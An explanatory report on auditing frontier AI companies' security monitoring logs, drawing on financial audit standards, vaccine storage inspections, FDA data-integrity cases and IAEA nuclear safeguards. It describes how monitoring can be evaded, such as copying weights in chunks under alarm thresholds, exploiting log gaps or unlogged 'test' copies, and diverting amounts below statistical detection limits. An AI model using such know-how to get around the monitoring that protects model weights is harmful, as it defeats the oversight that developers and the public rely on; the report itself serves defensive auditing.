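# Auditing AI Security Through Monitoring Logs: Evidence for Compute, Model Weights and Safety-Critical Hardware

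## What an audit of monitoring logs has to establish

Companies that build advanced AI models keep monitoring logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records of what happens around those models. Software records who opened which file, meters track how hard the processors are working, and sensors register who entered a server room and how warm it is. In an audit, someone who does not run the systems examines the logs, compares them with other evidence and gives an opinion on the company's account of its own security.

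Roughly, the audit has to test the claim that the company monitored these assets all the time and that every out-of-range event led to a recorded response. An out-of-range event is any reading or action beyond a limit the company set beforehand, such as a file transfer larger than any normal job needs. Even a million orderly log entries do not prove the claim, because a single unmonitored server or ignored alarm refutes it.

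*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the record of self-assessment in other industries justifies scepticism about AI companies that assess themselves. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many security details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. The paper proposes independent audits at one of four levels of assurance, with auditors given access to non-public information, and it includes model theft in their scope.

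### What the company is protecting

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, focuses on them because they are the product of the data, the algorithms and the enormous amount of processing that went into training. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which the study estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

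Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. Nothing goes missing, because the thief takes only a copy, and the thief can then make more copies beyond anyone's reach. The company's safeguards, such as blocking accounts or screening requests, run on its own servers and do not apply to a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Timing therefore matters a great deal to an auditor, since an alarm may save the weights if someone responds during the transfer, but afterwards it only documents the loss. The defender has one advantage, which is that the weights of leading models run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice.

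Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the processing time they supply. It needs monitoring because an intruder, or an employee with a private project, could use it to run unapproved work. Safety-critical hardware is equipment whose failure would remove a protection, such as the modules that store encryption keys, tamper sensors, cooling protection and cut-off switches. Much of it sits idle for months, and a broken tamper sensor can look exactly like one that has detected no tampering.

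### Five propositions

The company's claim is too broad to test all at once. It consists of five propositions, any one of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. Coverage: the company monitored everything that mattered. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around a main security system, so flawless logs of the main store are worth little if a forgotten copy sits on a test machine.
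2. Continuity: recording never stopped. A gap is a period in which a log should hold entries and holds none. A dead battery can cause one, and so can a person who switches off logging for an hour.
3. Accuracy: the readings matched what happened. A thermometer in the wrong corner of the room fills a log with wrong values at perfectly regular intervals.
4. Integrity: nobody changed or deleted entries afterwards. This is hardest to show where the people able to take the weights also administer the machines that store the log.
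5. Response: someone answered each out-of-range event in time, and a response record shows who acted, when, what they did and how they closed the case.

Judging response depends on the other requirements, because an auditor can only check how a company responded to events that reached the log. A company with no unanswered alarms may have an excellent security team, or it may have a sensor that never goes off. Integrity has a similar limit, since a sealed and unaltered log of a broken sensor still contains wrong readings.

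How hard each proposition is to establish depends on the attacker, and much of the vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND. Using the literature and interviews with 32 experts, its researchers listed 38 attack vectors for reaching model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. They also defined five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. For logging, SL1 calls for an access log or audit trail, SL2 for a log of all sensitive interactions, SL3 for continuous human review and automated anomaly detection, and SL4 for hardware protection of the logs.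 The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, so a log that meets SL2 may offer no defence against its own administrator. The researchers judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 (a draft standard for it has followed), and their experts agreed far less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. The researchers also warned that the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What counts as evidence

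Financial auditors have detailed rules on what evidence can support an opinion. The American rule is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies. Its international counterpart is ISA 500, which Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, has adopted as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). Both concern financial statements, so applying them to server logs is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

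Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less as its quality improves, but under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. A sensor that takes a reading every minute produces 525,600 readings a year, but if nobody ever calibrated it, the year's readings are no more reliable than the first day's.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the point at issue, and that depends partly on where the test starts. IAASA gives the example of a company's unpaid bills. To find out whether the books overstate them, the auditor can check that the recorded bills are real. To find bills the company left out, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as suppliers' statements or later payments. Similarly, tracing log entries to real events is the easier test and shows that those entries are true, but it cannot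 establish coverage or continuity. To find events missing from the log, the auditor has to start outside it, with a delivery note, a power meter or a count of the machines in the room, and look for the matching entry.

The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source above evidence from internal company sources alone. It also prefers evidence that auditors obtain directly to evidence that reaches them indirectly, and originals to copies. Outside evidence is useful in checking logs because the company has a stake in the result and controls the machines that produce them. An intruder who corrupts one internal record may well be able to corrupt others, but would need a second, quite different break-in to hide a secret training run from the electricity supplier's meter as well.

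The ranking has exceptions. As IAASA points out, an independent source may be unreliable if it is not knowledgeable about the subject. It may also lack detail. For example, a monthly electricity bill is unlikely to reveal a job that ran for two hours. Auditors therefore still need company logs. Under the PCAOB's conditions for using information the company produces, the auditor should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this, and should judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose.

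A company could alter evidence from an outside source before giving it to the auditor. For example, an AI company might download a cloud provider's log of every access to a storage account and pass it on. A new paragraph of the American standard covers this kind of electronic information and, according to PCAOB (2025), applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company received and handled it. They must then test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. Getting the log directly from the provider would avoid most of this difficulty.

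IAASA notes that some electronic information can't be retrieved after a time, so an auditor may have to ask the company to keep its logs. If a company deletes detailed logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrives at the end of December will find none from the first nine months of the year. IAASA also treats missing information as evidence in some cases, so a company's refusal to provide something can be informative.

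In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing rules, proposed a new version of ISA 500 with stronger requirements for judging the relevance and reliability of evidence, and invited comments until December 15. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so auditors will probably still have to work out for themselves how to apply them to server logs.

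### Design and operation

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure. Its design determines what it would achieve if carried out as planned. Its operating effectiveness is whether it worked throughout the audit period. Suppose an alarm is meant to go off whenever someone copies more than a terabyte at once. If a thief could copy the weights in 100-gigabyte pieces, the design is bad even if the alarm always works. If the threshold is sensible but the alerts go to the mailbox of an employee who left in March, the design is fine but the control has not operated effectively since then.

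IAASA describes testing whether a control operated by deciding in advance which conditions would indicate that it performed and which would count as deviations, then looking for both. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) place logging, monitoring and weight protection under what they call system-level audits. They see realism as the main advantage of these audits, because the auditor finds out whether controls work in live production. They report that existing assurance consists mostly of general security certificates and evaluations of particular models, and they found little evidence that it extends to a company's organisational controls.

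The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes three assessment methods in SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing security controls. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts them for contractors that hold sensitive government data. Examining means reviewing or analysing documents, records and mechanisms. Interviewing means discussing them with the people responsible. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. Interviews are the weakest method on their own, and under the PCAOB standard, asking staff cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control is effective.

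Ross and Pillitteri's scheme also covers missing evidence. An assessor can find a requirement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second finding may mean only that the assessor could not get enough information, so a company that has lost its logs is not presumed to have met the requirement.

### One door, four kinds of evidence

An invented example, a badge reader on a server room door, illustrates what each kind of evidence can establish. The company states that it monitored the door for all 92 days of July, August and September. Its policy requires the reader to record every entry and to send a signal once a minute to show that it is working. Any entry between 22:00 and 06:00 must raise an alarm, and a guard must reach the door within ten minutes. Entry outside working hours is a conventional trigger. TAMU-CC's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, a university security rule, gives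 it as an example of suspicious access, along with unusually long visits and entries out of sequence.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The company designed a control and set a time limit | Whether anyone switched the reader on |
| Screenshot of the reader's status page | The page showed the reader online at one moment, if the image is genuine | Every other moment of the 92 days |
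| Full log with response records | What the reader recorded, where the gaps are, and which alarms have a written answer | Entries that the reader missed, wrong times, later edits |
| Live test | Whether reader, alarm and guard worked on the day, and how fast | Whether they worked on other days |

The log takes longer to read than the policy and the screenshot, but it is worth the time. Over 92 days the door reader should have sent 132,480 signals, one for each minute. The log holds 132,433, so 47 minutes are missing. Continuity is 99.96 percent, but all the missing minutes fall in a single night, long enough for someone to walk in and remove a disk. The log also holds twelve night-time alarms, but only eleven have response records. The guard on duty for the twelfth says in an interview that he went to the door and forgot to write it down. That may be true, but without a record, the claim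 that every event led to a recorded response is false.

Three of the eleven recorded responses look late, at 12, 14 and 25 minutes. The auditor then runs a live test without warning the guards because, as the PCAOB notes, people may work differently when they know someone is watching. She enters with a test badge at 23:10 by her own clock, but the log records 23:04, so the reader's clock is six minutes slow. The guard arrives eight minutes later, at 23:18, and correctly writes that time in the response record. Anyone comparing the two records would have counted 14 minutes and called him late. If the clock was equally slow all summer, which the auditor still has to check, the three late responses took 6, 8 and 19 minutes, and only one of them broke the rule. A fast clock would have made late guards look punctual.

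Next she badges in with a colleague close behind her, and the log shows one entry for two people. Reading the log could not have revealed this design fault, because the claim is about people and the badge reader records only badges.

She also asks the firm that services the cooling system to send its visit records directly to her. The records list 14 visits, but the log has matching entries for only 13. The missing visit might fall within the 47-minute gap, the engineer might have followed someone else through the door, or the firm might have written down the wrong date. When evidence from two sources conflicts, the PCAOB standard directs the auditor to carry out the procedures needed to resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Here, that could mean checking the corridor camera and the engineer's timesheet before she signs any statement about who entered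 the room.

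## How inspectors check vaccine and medicine storage

Inspecting vaccine storage is similar to auditing access to a server room. A clinic's refrigerator runs all night with nobody beside it while a device records its temperature, and months later an inspector has to judge from the record whether the vaccines stayed within the right temperature range. The vaccines themselves may show no sign of damage, just as model weights show no sign of having been copied. According to CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026), a guide for clinics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a single exposure to freezing temperatures can completely destroy the potency of a refrigerated vaccine without changing how it looks.

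Parts of this guidance are mandatory for everyone in Vaccines for Children, a federal programme that has supplied free vaccines since 1994. CDC's *Vaccines for Children Program Operations Guide* (2026) reports about 37,000 providers (the clinics, pharmacies and other sites that store and give the vaccines) and 70 million doses in 2025. CDC funds 63 state, local and territorial health agencies to run the programme, and reviewers from those agencies inspect the providers.

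### Getting an accurate reading

A vaccine refrigerator must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and a freezer between −50°C and −15°C. Some products have narrower limits. Frozen mResvia, a vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV, must not get colder than −40°C, so a freezer at −45°C is too cold for it, even though that temperature is fine for most of the freezer's other contents. CDC therefore counts any temperature outside the range on a product's package insert, for any length of time, as an excursion.

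Providers in the programme must keep a digital data logger in every storage unit, and CDC recommends that it record the temperature at least every 30 minutes. A thermometer that keeps only the highest and lowest temperatures can show that a refrigerator reached 10°C, but a logger also shows when and for how long. Manufacturers need the duration to judge whether the vaccine is still usable. The thermostat can't replace either device, because its dial generally shows levels of coldness rather than temperatures.

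The probe belongs in the centre of the unit with vaccines around it, because near a wall, vent or door it may be colder or warmer than the vaccines. CDC favours a buffered probe, which sits in a material such as glycol or glass beads so that its temperature follows that of the vaccine rather than the air. A central reading is a poor guide to the temperature by the door, so the vaccines should stand 2 to 3 inches (5 to 8 cm) from the walls, floor and door. A reviewer has to check the positions of both the probe and the vaccines.

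CDC recommends temperature loggers accurate to ±0.5°C. If a logger shows 7.8°C all night, the true temperature could be anywhere from 7.3°C to 8.3°C, so an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the vaccines stayed below 8°C. A cautious auditor would treat any reading within 0.5°C of a limit as inconclusive, and would accept only readings between 2.5°C and 7.5°C as confirming that the vaccines were between 2°C and 8°C.

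Loggers also drift as they age. In calibration testing, a laboratory compares the device with a reference instrument traceable to a national standard. CDC calls for testing every two to three years, or on the manufacturer's recommended schedule, and again if someone drops the device. Providers must replace a logger that is off by more than half a degree. The certificate should show the model, serial number, test date and a pass. It is worth checking that the serial number matches the logger in the refrigerator, because the certificate covers only the device that was tested. If a logger fails, every reading since its last pass is in doubt, possibly three years of them, because nobody knows when it began to drift.

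CDC has no authority to test or endorse private companies' products, so the "CDC-compliant" label that suppliers sometimes use is not evidence that equipment meets CDC's recommendations. Providers need a backup logger with a different calibration date so that monitoring can continue while the main one is away for testing. CDC advises against keeping the backup in the refrigerator because the two devices may show different temperatures and confuse staff, though an auditor might want to know about the difference.

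### Reviewing the log and recording an event

At the start of each workday, staff must record the minimum and maximum temperature since the last check, with the date, the time and their name. CDC's *Temperature Monitoring*, a web page for health care providers, lists this as a programme requirement, along with keeping logs for three years and following set steps after an excursion. CDC also advises reviewing the data weekly for changes in trend, such as a nightly low that falls from 4°C to 2.5°C over a month without crossing the limit. North Carolina's health department requires this weekly review in its storage plan (NCDHHS, 2025).

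If nobody took a reading, staff should leave the entry blank. This may be the guide's most useful rule for auditors, because a blank shows how long the gap in readings lasted, while a number filled in from memory hides the gap by looking like any other reading. A handwritten log with no blanks in three years deserves closer checking, since holidays and staff illness would probably have caused some missed readings.

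Alarms on loggers are only recommended, so in some clinics a fault on a Friday night may go unnoticed until Monday. For example, staff might read 5°C at 17:00 on Friday and find the refrigerator at 11°C at 08:00 on Monday. With only a plain thermometer, they can't tell whether the vaccines were out of range for a few minutes or almost 63 hours. If a logger shows the temperature passing 8°C at 02:30 on Sunday, they know it was 29 and a half hours. CDC's *Vaccine Storage Troubleshooting Worksheet* (2026) has a space for the time since the last acceptable reading, which is the longest the vaccines can have been out of range.

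Between them, the toolkit and the worksheet call for a record of:

- the date and time, the person reporting, and the temperatures of the unit and the room
- what happened, how long the vaccines may have been out of range, and whether any patient received them
- each affected vaccine, with its lot number, expiry date, number of doses, earlier excursions and total time out of range
- what else was in the unit, any earlier problems, and possible causes such as a cracked door seal
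- what staff did and how quickly, whom they contacted, what instructions they received, and how they will prevent a repeat
- what finally became of the vaccines.

The running total is needed because potency falls with every exposure and never recovers, so several short exposures can matter even if each looks trivial. Staff must label exposed vaccines "do not use" and move them to proper storage. They may not use or discard them until the health agency or the manufacturer, which has the data on how the product withstands heat and cold, responds. The staff responsible for the refrigerator therefore don't decide whether the vaccines are still usable. An AI company lacks that separation if its operations team can dismiss its own alarms as harmless.

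### A test with independent loggers

All of this depends on logs that providers keep themselves. *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, CDC's parent department, describes a direct test of such logs. In April and May 2011, the office's inspectors visited 45 providers, nine in each of the five jurisdictions that ordered the most vaccine: California, Florida, Georgia, New York City and Texas. They placed calibrated loggers beside the providers' own thermometers in 86 refrigerators and freezers and left them for two weeks. Each logger took a reading every 15 minutes, for a total of more than 1,300 readings per logger. The providers sent in their own logs for the same two weeks, and the inspectors also collected logs for 2010.

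Under the looser rules of the time, providers recorded the temperature twice a day and could use many kinds of thermometer. The results are therefore a historical test of self-kept logs and don't measure how clinics perform now.

| | Providers' own logs | Inspectors' loggers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Calendar year 2010 | Two weeks in spring 2011 |
| Frequency | Twice per working day | Every 15 minutes |
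| Providers out of range | 12 of 45, with at least one such reading | 34 of 45, each for at least 5 hours in total |
| Share of readings out of range | 74 of a possible 11,520 at those 12 providers (0.6 percent) | 13 percent in refrigerators, 17 percent in freezers |

Many providers did far worse than five hours, which is 1.5 percent of two weeks. Eleven freezers were too warm for more than 120 hours, and one refrigerator was too warm for 265 of the 336 hours. Most of the failing refrigerators were too cold, however, and at eight providers the refrigerated vaccines reached freezing point or below, which can ruin them outright. The 34 providers held 9,173 doses worth about $369,000.

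The inspectors estimated the 11,520 readings rather than counting log entries. They assumed that each provider had one refrigerator and one freezer and read both twice a day, 20 days a month, for a total of 960 readings a year. They then multiplied 960 by 12, the number of providers whose logs showed any out-of-range reading. If the estimate covered all 45 providers, the 74 out-of-range readings would be less than 0.2 percent of the total. Three of the 12 providers had recorded no action in response. The other nine had taken steps such as adjusting the temperature, moving the vaccines or calling the manufacturer.

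Infrequent checks probably don't explain the difference. If a refrigerator is out of range 13 percent of the time, about 13 percent of checks made at random moments should find it out of range. At the rates the inspectors measured, a typical provider's 960 readings would have included about 144 that were out of range, but all 45 providers together recorded only 74. Staff checked at opening and closing time, not at random, and the faults may have clustered at other hours, but it would take a lot of clustering to produce a difference that large.

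Inspectors could compare each log entry from the same two weeks with their own reading taken within minutes of it. Every provider had at least one entry that differed from the inspectors' reading. Small differences mean little because staff usually rounded to the nearest degree, but 24 providers had a refrigerator entry that was off by at least 5°F (2.8°C). One log showed 40°F (about 4°C) when the logger beside the thermometer measured 23°F (−5°C). Either the thermometers were wrong or staff recorded the temperatures incorrectly, and inspectors could not tell which from the comparison alone.

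Missing proof of calibration does not seem to explain why vaccines were kept out of temperature range. Of the 45 providers, 38 had at least one thermometer without such proof, and 28 of those 38 had vaccines out of range for five hours or more. So did six of the other seven. Seven is a small group, but the result makes sense, because a calibration certificate shows that a thermometer is accurate, and an accurate thermometer does not keep a refrigerator cold if nobody acts on its readings.

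The HHS Office of Inspector General chose the 45 providers for variety, from high-volume jurisdictions and within 100 miles of the agencies' offices, so the 76 percent failure rate (34 of 45) cannot be generalised to the 44,000 providers then in the programme. The inspectors' loggers could be off by 1°F (0.6°C) at the relevant temperatures, and the results are not adjusted for this. Moving the limits by 1°F in the providers' favour would cut the share of readings out of range from 13 to 8 percent in refrigerators and from 17 to 11 percent in freezers, so instrument error could account for roughly a third of the out-of-range readings. Comparing logs from 2010 with measurements from 2011 also assumes that the equipment behaved much the same in both years.

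The providers also had two weeks' notice of the visit and knew that the inspectors' loggers were in their refrigerators, so they had every reason to be more careful than usual. This would bias the results in the opposite direction. For an auditor of AI infrastructure, the method is more useful than the percentages. Placing an independent instrument beside the company's own and comparing the two reading by reading can reveal errors that would not show up in the company's log alone.

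### How much a site visit adds

Under the current rules, a reviewer must visit each provider in person at least every 24 months. The reviewer checks the storage units, the position and certificate of each logger, the temperature records and the responses to excursions. CDC tells the agencies to ask for at least the last three months of logs. If visits are 24 months apart and an agency asks only for that minimum, the other 21 months of logs could go unreviewed by anyone outside the clinic.

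Some rules are meant to stop providers from preparing answers. Reviewers must ask the questions exactly as written and may never show them to providers, and staff should not assess their own workplace. However, the agency agrees the date with the provider and confirms it a day or two ahead. Only 5 percent of providers must receive an unannounced storage visit each year, or about 1,850 visits. Agencies should choose these providers based on past problems, time since the last visit and how near they are to other providers due for a visit. If agencies chose at random, a provider could expect an unannounced visit about once every 20 years.

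The 2012 study also suggests how much routine agency visits miss. Agencies had made routine visits to 25 of its 45 providers in the previous 12 months, and the inspectors compared their results with the agencies' on 22 questions that both had covered. The agencies had found an average of two unmet requirements per provider. The inspectors found an average of six, and 21 of the 25 providers did worse than before. Two were keeping vaccines in dormitory-style refrigerators, which the programme bans for permanent storage because they cannot hold a steady temperature. An agency reviewer had visited one of them less than two months earlier. Five had no routine or emergency storage plan, although agency reviewers had recorded 5 to 344 days earlier that they did.

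The HHS Office of Inspector General could not tell whether the agency reviewers had been wrong or the providers' practices had worsened since the reviews. A decline is plausible over 344 days, but over five days it is more likely that the reviewer marked the requirement as met without seeing the plan. Either way, an AI auditor should be wary of relying on another party's recent inspection, even an official one.

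The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Vaccines for Children Program Recipients Did Not Conduct Site Visits* (2023) examined providers active in the year to June 2021 and found that compliance visits were late at 11,499 of 39,120 (29 percent). Of the 61 agencies then in the programme, 43 fell short of the 5 percent minimum for storage visits. Those 43 should have made storage visits to 1,268 providers but visited only 277, and 23 of them made none.

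The pandemic explains much of this. CDC suspended visits in March 2020 and let agencies resume them at their discretion from May, and only 718 of the late compliance visits had been due before the suspension. But the auditors also found that CDC had no written procedures for overseeing the agencies and that its tracking system sent no reminders about overdue visits. After visits that found problems, the agencies also failed to verify 33,316 of 127,594 corrective actions by the deadline. Providers completed about 43 percent of the late actions within another week, but 1,075 were still open in January 2022.

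In a smaller finding, the audit identified gaps in the oversight of approved depots, which store vaccine in bulk and are due a storage visit every year. CDC said it had three. Two had gone three years without a visit. The third was missing from the tracking data because the local agency had enrolled it incorrectly, so the system could not flag an overdue visit there.

### Mapping and investigation in medicine storage

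A medicines warehouse is too big to monitor with one probe, so the operator does temperature mapping before using it. This involves placing loggers throughout the space for several days, finding the warmest and coldest spots, and putting the permanent sensors there. The European Union's 2013 guidelines on good distribution practice require mapping before a storage area comes into use and again after significant changes. Clinics seldom need to do it because, as CDC (2026) notes, purpose-built vaccine refrigerators come already mapped, with the probe in the best position.

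A hypothetical cold room shows why temperature mapping matters. Its only sensor is by the door and reads between 4°C and 6°C all year. The operator then places 20 loggers around the room for a week and finds that the top shelf at the back is always 3.2°C warmer than the area by the door. Whenever the door sensor reads above 4.8°C, medicines on that shelf are above 8°C. The door sensor's log is complete, accurate and unaltered, but an inspector relying on it alone would have wrongly concluded that a good part of the stock never went above 8°C.

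Sensors at the hottest and coldest points also provide evidence about the whole storage area, because if those points stay within range, so does everything between them. An AI company that says it monitors all access to its model weights is making a similarly broad claim. It should be able to show how it found the most exposed points, as well as what its monitoring recorded there.

When storage conditions go out of range, medicines companies have to carry out a deviation investigation. American manufacturing rules (21 CFR Part 211) require a company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already shipped the batch, and to extend the investigation to other batches that might have the same fault. The company then draws up a corrective and preventive action plan. If a fan failed in a cold room, for example, the corrective action is to replace it, and a preventive action might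 be to replace the same model in four other rooms before those fail too. The company also has to check later that the plan worked.

### Data integrity and the case of Ava Inc.

Medicines regulators also have detailed rules for records, which they call data integrity rules. Under Part 211, only authorised people may change production records, and laboratory records must include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a product meets its specifications. Part 11 of the same title covers electronic records. It requires an audit trail, which is a secure, computer-generated log that shows who created, changed or deleted a record and when, and preserves the earlier value. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says records should be attributable, legible, complete, original, accurate and contemporaneous. Contemporaneous means recorded at the time of the event, and CDC's rule about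 blank entries applies the same principle to refrigerator logs.

The European counterpart is Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, which covers computerised systems. The current version dates from 2011 and applies until a revised text takes effect. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, drafted the revision with its EU counterparts. The draft, *Annex 11*, has separate sections on alarms, audit trails, and identity and access management. The European Commission is revising the chapter on documentation alongside it, so that records stay complete and readable throughout their life in any format. According to *Annex 11 Draft*, an analysis for the industry, the drafts came out on July 7, 2025, with comments open until October 7 and final versions planned from 2026.

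FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) shows how an inspector can check an audit trail against other records. FDA sent the letter in April 2026 to Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois, after an inspection the previous October. The audit trail for one of Ava's instruments, which identifies substances by how they absorb infrared light, showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025. The instrument's daily usage log and other test records showed that staff had been testing drugs on it during that time.

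Neither record looked wrong by itself, since an instrument can easily stand idle for eight days, and the inspectors found the problem only by comparing the two. As with the cooling engineer's missing visit, they could not tell from the mismatch alone which record was false. The audit trail may have lost entries, as an analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed, or somebody may have deleted them. Or the tests may never have happened, and the usage log was false. FDA could find a violation without settling this, because under any of these explanations Ava lacked complete and accurate data to support its test results.

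The inspectors also found that analysts shared one username and password on equipment that tests for impurities, so log entries could be traced to the account but not to a person. The analysts had administrator rights that let them change and delete results, and the inspectors found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The company had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails, so even complete trails could have gone unreviewed.

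Perhaps the most instructive finding is about "trial injections", in which analysts ran a sample through an instrument before the official test. In one case, the trials gave results outside the specification. The analyst repeated the test and got a result within it, and the company reported only that result and did not investigate the failures. One of Ava's written procedures called for trial injections and stated that they were for information only and not part of the raw data. A log could therefore be complete by the company's own definition and still leave out failing results. An auditor of AI systems could face the same problem if a company's logging policy exempts "test" copies of its model weights.

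Ava replied that an employee had broken the rules by deleting files and that a software update had let users bypass access restrictions. The company disabled automatic updates, tightened access, trained staff and removed the instructions for trial injections. The FDA found the response inadequate, partly because the company had not looked back far enough to learn how widespread the problems were. The agency asked for an independent review of every trial injection in the past five years, an inventory of all laboratory computer systems with each user's privileges, and an investigation that included interviews with current and former employees. It also asked whether the people responsible could still influence the data.

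### Carelessness and deceit

Vaccine inspection, and to a lesser extent medicines inspection, works on the assumption that an operator who breaks the rules is more often careless than deceitful. The provider owns the logger, decides where the probe sits between visits, writes up the daily readings and usually knows when the reviewer is coming. A provider who wanted to cheat could move the probe to a better refrigerator, and the log would show acceptable temperatures. The programme has procedures for fraud, and an agency must open a file on a provider that repeatedly breaks the same rule, but the everyday checks rely on providers keeping honest records.

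The assumption that providers aren't trying to fool inspectors seems about right for vaccines. The best evidence in the 2012 study is that 16 of the 45 providers still had expired vaccines when the inspectors arrived, despite two weeks' notice, and 13 of them kept the expired doses with usable ones. The expired doses were on average 186 days out of date. A provider trying to fool the inspectors would surely have removed those doses first.

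Some logs may still be deliberately falsified. A provider that reports an excursion may lose the stock, have to call children back for another dose and, in some jurisdictions, replace the lost vaccine at its own expense. It can avoid all of this by writing down 4°C. This incentive may partly explain some of the suspiciously clean logs from 2010, though the study could not separate its effect from those of bad thermometers and inattention.

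Another reason light checks can work for refrigerators is that the timing of a compressor failure doesn't depend on when readings are taken, so even occasional readings have a fair chance of catching it. But a person who wants to steal model weights or hide a training run can study the monitoring first and act where it is weakest. Nuclear material inspection is a closer precedent for that case, because inspectors have to allow for an operator who is deliberately deceiving them.

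## How inspectors check nuclear material when the operator may deceive them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, start from declarations by a plant's operator and its government, but inspectors also plan for the possibility that the two are lying together.

The IAEA plans for deception without accusing any country of it. When its analysts work out how a country could obtain enough material for a bomb, they consider what is technically possible, regardless of the country's intentions. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to conceal a diversion, the agency's term for taking material out of peaceful use. Most of these have a matching countermeasure.

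| How an operator might hide missing material | How inspectors can detect it |
|---|---|
| Falsify the records | Measure a random sample of containers |
| Take so little that the loss looks like measurement error | Test the figures statistically, over several periods |
| Borrow material from another plant during an inspection | Inspect both plants at once, or arrive at short notice |
| Replace fuel with dummies | Measure radiation as well as counting items |
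| Tamper with seals or cameras | Use seals and housings that show interference |
| Keep inspectors out | No technical remedy |

An AI auditor could start with a similar list of ways the company might hide a stolen file or an unapproved training run, then look for a test that would expose each one.

In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Even with this much monitoring, the agency offers only "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

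### The declaration and the material balance

Most countries have agreed to declare all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors have to check that the declaration is correct and that it is complete, which is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency reformed its methods in the 1990s after undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in countries it was already inspecting.

Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas. These are areas for which the operator can measure everything that enters, everything that leaves and everything present at a given time. From time to time the operator measures the whole stock, inspectors verify the result, and both sides calculate the balance for the period since the last stocktaking:

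**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Receipts include anything the plant produces, and shipments include waste and other recorded losses. If the material consists of separate, identifiable items such as fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Powders, liquids and gases almost never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

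A hypothetical plutonium fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 400 kg, ships 396 kg and ends the year with 101 kg. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 400 − 396 − 101 = 3 kg. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard deviation of 1 kg, meaning that about two thirds of such measurements fall within 1 kg of the true value. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 kg. This is 0.5 percent of the year's receipts, which matches the uncertainty the IAEA expects for plutonium fuel plants.

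A common test raises an alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations from zero, which here means more than 4 kg. The missing 3 kg therefore raises no alarm. It could easily be measurement error, but it could also have been stolen. The test is still useful because the plant is small enough for it to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium about 98 percent of the time. The IAEA calls 8 kg a significant quantity, the amount from which a bomb can't be ruled out.

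In a plant ten times as large with the same relative accuracy, the standard deviation is 20 kg and the alarm threshold is 40 kg. A theft of 8 kg would trigger an alarm only about 5 percent of the time. Measuring more accurately and dividing the plant into smaller balance areas both raise the chance of detection.

A thief in the small plant could take 3 kg a year without ever setting off the annual alarm, so inspectors also add up the balances over several years. After four years the total is 12 kg. Each closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the errors in the intermediate stock measurements cancel, and the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.2 kg. The total is therefore well beyond two standard deviations. This works only if the errors vary from one measurement to the next. A scale that always reads 0.5 percent too high produces the same error every year,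 and repeating the measurement does not remove it.

If the operator takes 8 kg but lists it as part of the closing stock, the books still balance, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the containers. The IAEA calculates how many to check with the formula n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the sample size, N is the number of containers, D is the number the operator would have had to empty, and β is the accepted chance of missing all the emptied ones. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, stealing 8 kg means emptying four. A 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the four requires a random sample of 44 containers, and a 50 percent chance requires 16.

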